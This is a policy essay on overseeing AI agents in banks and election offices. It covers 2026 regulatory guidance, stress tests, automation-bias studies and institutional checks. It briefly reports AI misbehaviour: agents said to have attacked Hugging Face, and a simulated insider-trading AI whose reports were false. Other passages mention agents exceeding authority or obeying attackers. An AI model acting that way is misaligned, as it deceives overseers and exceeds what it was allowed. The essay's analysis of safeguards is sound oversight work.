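In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who have the knowledge, independence and influence within the bank to get a model changed. Banks should normally validate a model before using it, compare its predictions with what happens, and consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

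This is sensible advice, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software, which is probably the kind that caused Knight Capital's losses. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

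British regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers firms that want to offer or use agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reported that senior managers stay responsible even if another company supplies the agent, and must take "reasonable steps" to understand its risks. The FCA can fine firms that break its rules and ban individuals from regulated work. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, it also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and to work out how they would recognise an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do.

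An earlier October document from the FCA on good and poor AI practice advises firms to keep fallback options and to know how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the document creates no new regulatory expectations.

### What happened to Britain's AI stress tests

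In January 2026 the UK parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee also asked for Financial Conduct Authority guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' duties, and for financial oversight of the major AI and cloud suppliers. The law firm HFW noted that the committee cannot impose legal obligations.

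In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation on the Bank's behalf. She agreed that stress tests are useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead include AI in its existing tests and run simulations to see whether AI traders might herd.

By October, the Bank of England was considering AI-caused turmoil as one option for its next system-wide financial exercise but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, acknowledged that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. The Bank confirmed that its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario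 with the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

The 2027 test covers only part of what the committee wanted. It will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services, but the committee was also worried about markets, where many AI systems could sell at the same moment even if they were all working correctly. The Bank is studying that problem in Project Logos, which uses simulated markets with AI agents as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The simulations may explain when agents herd, but they won't show whether a particular bank could survive the resulting sell-off.

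The government has done more about suppliers. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle came under financial oversight on 13 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. Five more suppliers, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, followed in November, but regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. OpenAI is not among the nine, although three quarters of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models.

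### Senator Warner's bill

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The act was still a bill in late 2026.

The bill's main purpose is to open online services to agents. A June summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposed that agents owe users a duty of loyalty, protect users' data, and have secure access to a range of platforms. The draft covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users, including personal finance platforms, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. That threshold would exclude nearly all banks, and the introduced bill may differ from the draft.

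A duty of loyalty would help stop an agent from recommending whichever savings account pays its developer a commission. It wouldn't prevent a bank run, because agents that withdraw their owners' money at the first sign of trouble are acting loyally.

### Advice for election offices

The most specific advice on AI for election offices isn't binding. The Brennan Center's *Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration* (2023) recommends that offices choose the simplest tool that meets their needs, keep people involved in final decisions that affect voters, plan for the tool to fail, and let voters challenge its results. Juneja's guide for International IDEA, which suggests running AI alongside an existing counting method, isn't binding either.

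The federal *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0* (2021) require voting systems to be software-independent, but states can choose whether to adopt them. Some binding rules apply regardless of what software officials use, such as Germany's requirement that citizens be able to check the count. These rules have an advantage over rules about AI because officials don't first have to decide whether a tool such as EagleAI actually uses AI.

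### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced resisted wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

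Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of such training. Both groups could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other. The trial was small, but its result is discouraging for a law under which overseers are meant to "remain aware" of automation bias.

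The design of the checking task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. An election office that makes clerks fill in a form whenever they disagree with the software should therefore expect them to disagree less often. Financial rewards for accuracy had no consistent effect in the study, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

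The most relevant study for banking is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

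*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), however, found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than to follow the same advice from a human expert. It reported three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, many of them civil servants. The problem may therefore be deference to advice in general, which could still harm a borrower whose loan officer defers to a wrong score.

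In North Carolina's pilot, people also overruled the software nearly every time it flagged a signature. The county boards there had few cases, met in public, and started by presuming that a signature was genuine. Reviewers can disagree with a machine when the procedure encourages them to.

A more accurate system can be harder to oversee because its errors are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of them, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Checking payments is a different task, but an employee who has approved 500 correct payments in a row probably won't look closely at the next one.

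### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He found that most assume people can accurately judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, although the evidence suggests they can't.

He argues that such policies can make things worse. Suppose an election office wants software that is wrong about most of the voters it flags for removal. The public might refuse to allow it unless the office promises that a person makes every decision. The office can make that promise even if the clerk reviewing the names has ten seconds for each and usually agrees with the software. The promise makes a bad system acceptable to the public, and when the system removes an eligible voter, the office can blame the clerk.

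Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works in practice. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. This seems right for voter rolls, where an office could test its clerks by secretly adding known errors to their lists. But the approval process could become a formality too, and a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong removals is still worth having if the office would otherwise use the software without one. Green's argument is strongest when people agreed to the software because a reviewer would check it.

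Human review can also reduce accuracy. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Such pairs tended to do better together when the person alone was more accurate than the AI alone. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she has information that the system lacks.

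### Too fast, too many and too little information

Suppose a bank's software prepares 10,000 payments a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 333 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 44 employees for seven and a half hours each. If the bank assigns five people, they can spend an average of 13.5 seconds on each payment.

The bank could have people check only the payments that the software considers doubtful, but then nobody would see the errors it was confident about. A better plan would add a random sample. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be

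$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

so a clean sample is fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%. A few employees could manage this with time for a proper check. The sample would reveal whether the system is reliable, although it would miss most individual mistakes.

Speed is a harder limit on oversight, because a person can't review a share trade that takes a fraction of a second or stop an instant payment that has already settled. Agents that act before anyone reviews their actions are already fairly common. Business Quarter reported that in the British survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

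Reviewers also lack information. The clerk in Missouri caught a wrong flag because her office had a record of the man's registration that the database lacked. A reviewer who sees only the software's data is unlikely to catch such an error. According to Legal 500, 81% of British respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for important third-party AI systems.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that this undermines a basic assumption of regulation. A regulator holds a firm responsible because the firm can foresee and control its risks. But a bank doesn't know the weaknesses of the model it uses, and the developer who does know them doesn't know how the bank will use it. Asking the model to explain its decision may not help, because the explanation need not match how it reached the decision. The paper recommends that regulation cover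 developers and other suppliers as well as banks. Microsoft funded the research, but this recommendation would add to Microsoft's own duties.

### Checks that depend less on one person

Institutions had to control fallible and dishonest people long before AI, and many of their methods would work on software too. The table compares eight of these methods.

| Check | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where it fails |
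|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction limits | An agent exceeds its authority or obeys an attacker | Large urgent payments have to wait | Many agents act together, each within its limit |
| Two-person approval | One employee makes a mistake or cheats | Extra staff time | Both people trust the same misleading screen |
| Delayed settlement | A mistaken payment is irreversible | Honest payments arrive late | Nobody investigates during the delay |
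| Trading halts | Programs drive a price down faster than people can react | Investors can't sell when they want to | Traders rush to sell before the halt |
| Diversity of models | Many systems fail at once | More testing, and more frequent small failures | Different models share data or a supplier |
| Independent records | A system hides or misreports what it did | Storage, staff time and risks to privacy | Nobody examines the records in time |
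| Appeal before removal from a roll | Software flags an eligible voter | Invalid entries stay on the roll longer | The notice never reaches the voter |
| A named person who is liable | Managers neglect a system's risks | Slower and more cautious adoption | The person could not have prevented the harm |

A daily transaction limit of £500 per customer restricts what a criminal can take by hijacking one customer's agent. But if a million agents each withdraw £500 on the same morning, the bank has to find £500 million. Limits for each customer, which are among the controls Barr proposed, therefore protect much better against theft than against a bank run. A cap on all agents' combined withdrawals would slow the run, though customers might take it as a sign that the bank was in trouble.

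**Two-person approval.** In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. All three people who approved the payment wrongly believed that ticking one box on the screen would keep the rest of the money inside the bank, according to the court ruling *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

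Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will both miss only 16% if their mistakes are independent, but still 40% if the second always relies on the first. The second reviewer should therefore work from separate information, such as the original contract, without knowing what the first decided. The same applies to a second AI system, which adds little if it runs on the same model.

Since October 2024, British banks that suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Delaying settlement gives people time to use a veto that would otherwise be useless. It can also disrupt a house purchase that depends on the payment, or leave another bank without money it was counting on.

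Delays can also encourage the panic they are supposed to slow. In March 2020, investors withdrew money from some American money market funds partly because they feared the funds would suspend withdrawals. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the funds' power to do this. Routine delays on all large payments should be safer than delays a bank imposes only when it is in trouble, because routine delays aren't a sign of trouble.

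US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and close for the day if it falls by 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. In January 2016, China's exchanges used tighter limits, pausing at a 5% fall and closing for the day at 7%. They closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators quickly suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had sold early because they feared being unable to sell later, and AI traders may be better than people at predicting when a halt is close.

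Using different AI models makes it less likely that all banks will fail together. Suppose ten banks rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing this year. If five of them switch to a second, independent model with the same risk, the chance that all ten fail together falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance that at least five fail together nearly doubles, to about 2%, because a failure of either model is now enough. The split is worthwhile if five healthy banks can support the other five, which is likely in a payment outage and less certain in a market panic. Using different models also helps little if they run on the same cloud service.

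**Independent records.** The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the firms that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Logs that it couldn't edit would have exposed the simulated insider trader, whose own reports were false. Paper ballots serve the same purpose in elections, and risk-limiting audits ensure that people check them. Banks could check their records more often, by auditing a random sample of an agent's payments every day. Records only show what has already happened, so institutions also need a way to reverse the damage, such as a delay before decisions become final.

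Voters need a hearing before they are removed from the rolls, because a voter who wins her appeal after election day has still lost her vote. US federal law helps by prohibiting most systematic removal programmes in the 90 days before a federal election. But in October 2024, within that period, the Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing about 1,600 people who the state said were noncitizens, while a legal challenge went on.

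An appeal also shifts work from the office to the voter, who has to receive the letter, understand it and find her documents. The appeal protects her much better if the office must prove that her registration is invalid and can't treat silence as an admission. A few invalid entries would then stay on the roll, but the Iowa records suggest that hardly anyone uses an extra registration to vote twice. Officials can also let a disputed voter cast a provisional ballot, which they set aside and count only if they confirm she is eligible.

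One check is to make a named person liable. Britain's financial rules already make senior managers personally accountable, and the country's digital regulators have confirmed that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation using it, according to Legal 500. A manager who could lose her career has good reason to ask how a system works before it goes live.

However, Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility usually depends on what a person could have foreseen, which may be very little with an autonomous agent. Madeleine Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which is that people often blame an automated system's failure on the nearest human, even when that person barely controlled it. Liability works best when it falls on someone with the authority to refuse the system or switch it off, such as a chief executive or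 an election director, rather than on the clerk on duty.

### When do checks cost more than they save?

Defenders of delegation reply that these checks could defeat the purpose of automating. If two employees must approve every payment and then wait a day, the bank gains little from the software. Delays also cause harm that nobody counts, such as when a small business can't pay its staff. And not all regulators want more rules. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that delegation and disloyal agents are old problems, and he didn't call for new regulations, Legal 500 reported.

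The objection is right about small payments. A check is worth its cost if

$$p \times L \times r > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of an error, $L$ is the loss from it, $r$ is the share of errors that the check catches, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one payment out of 1,000, a reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, and two minutes of her time cost £1. Checking a £50 payment prevents an average loss of 3p, which is a waste of money. Checking a £100,000 payment prevents an average loss of £60, which is a bargain. A bank could therefore release small payments at once and hold the few large ones, and it would keep most of the benefit.

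But a bank that uses this formula will count only its own losses. If its system helps to start a crisis, other banks and taxpayers bear much of the cost, so the bank will spend too little on protection unless a regulator requires more. The formula is even less useful in elections, because there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of wrongly removing a voter. Saving 1,000 hours of clerks' time doesn't justify removing 50 eligible citizens.

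A less labor-intensive approach is to give software more freedom over decisions where its mistakes are easiest to repair. A bank can let software block cards instantly but make very large payments wait for a person. North Carolina's pilot followed the same principle by leaving all rejections to the county board. Most voters would have benefited from automation, and the board would have needed to review only the 11% whom the software flagged. However, a few forged signatures may get through.
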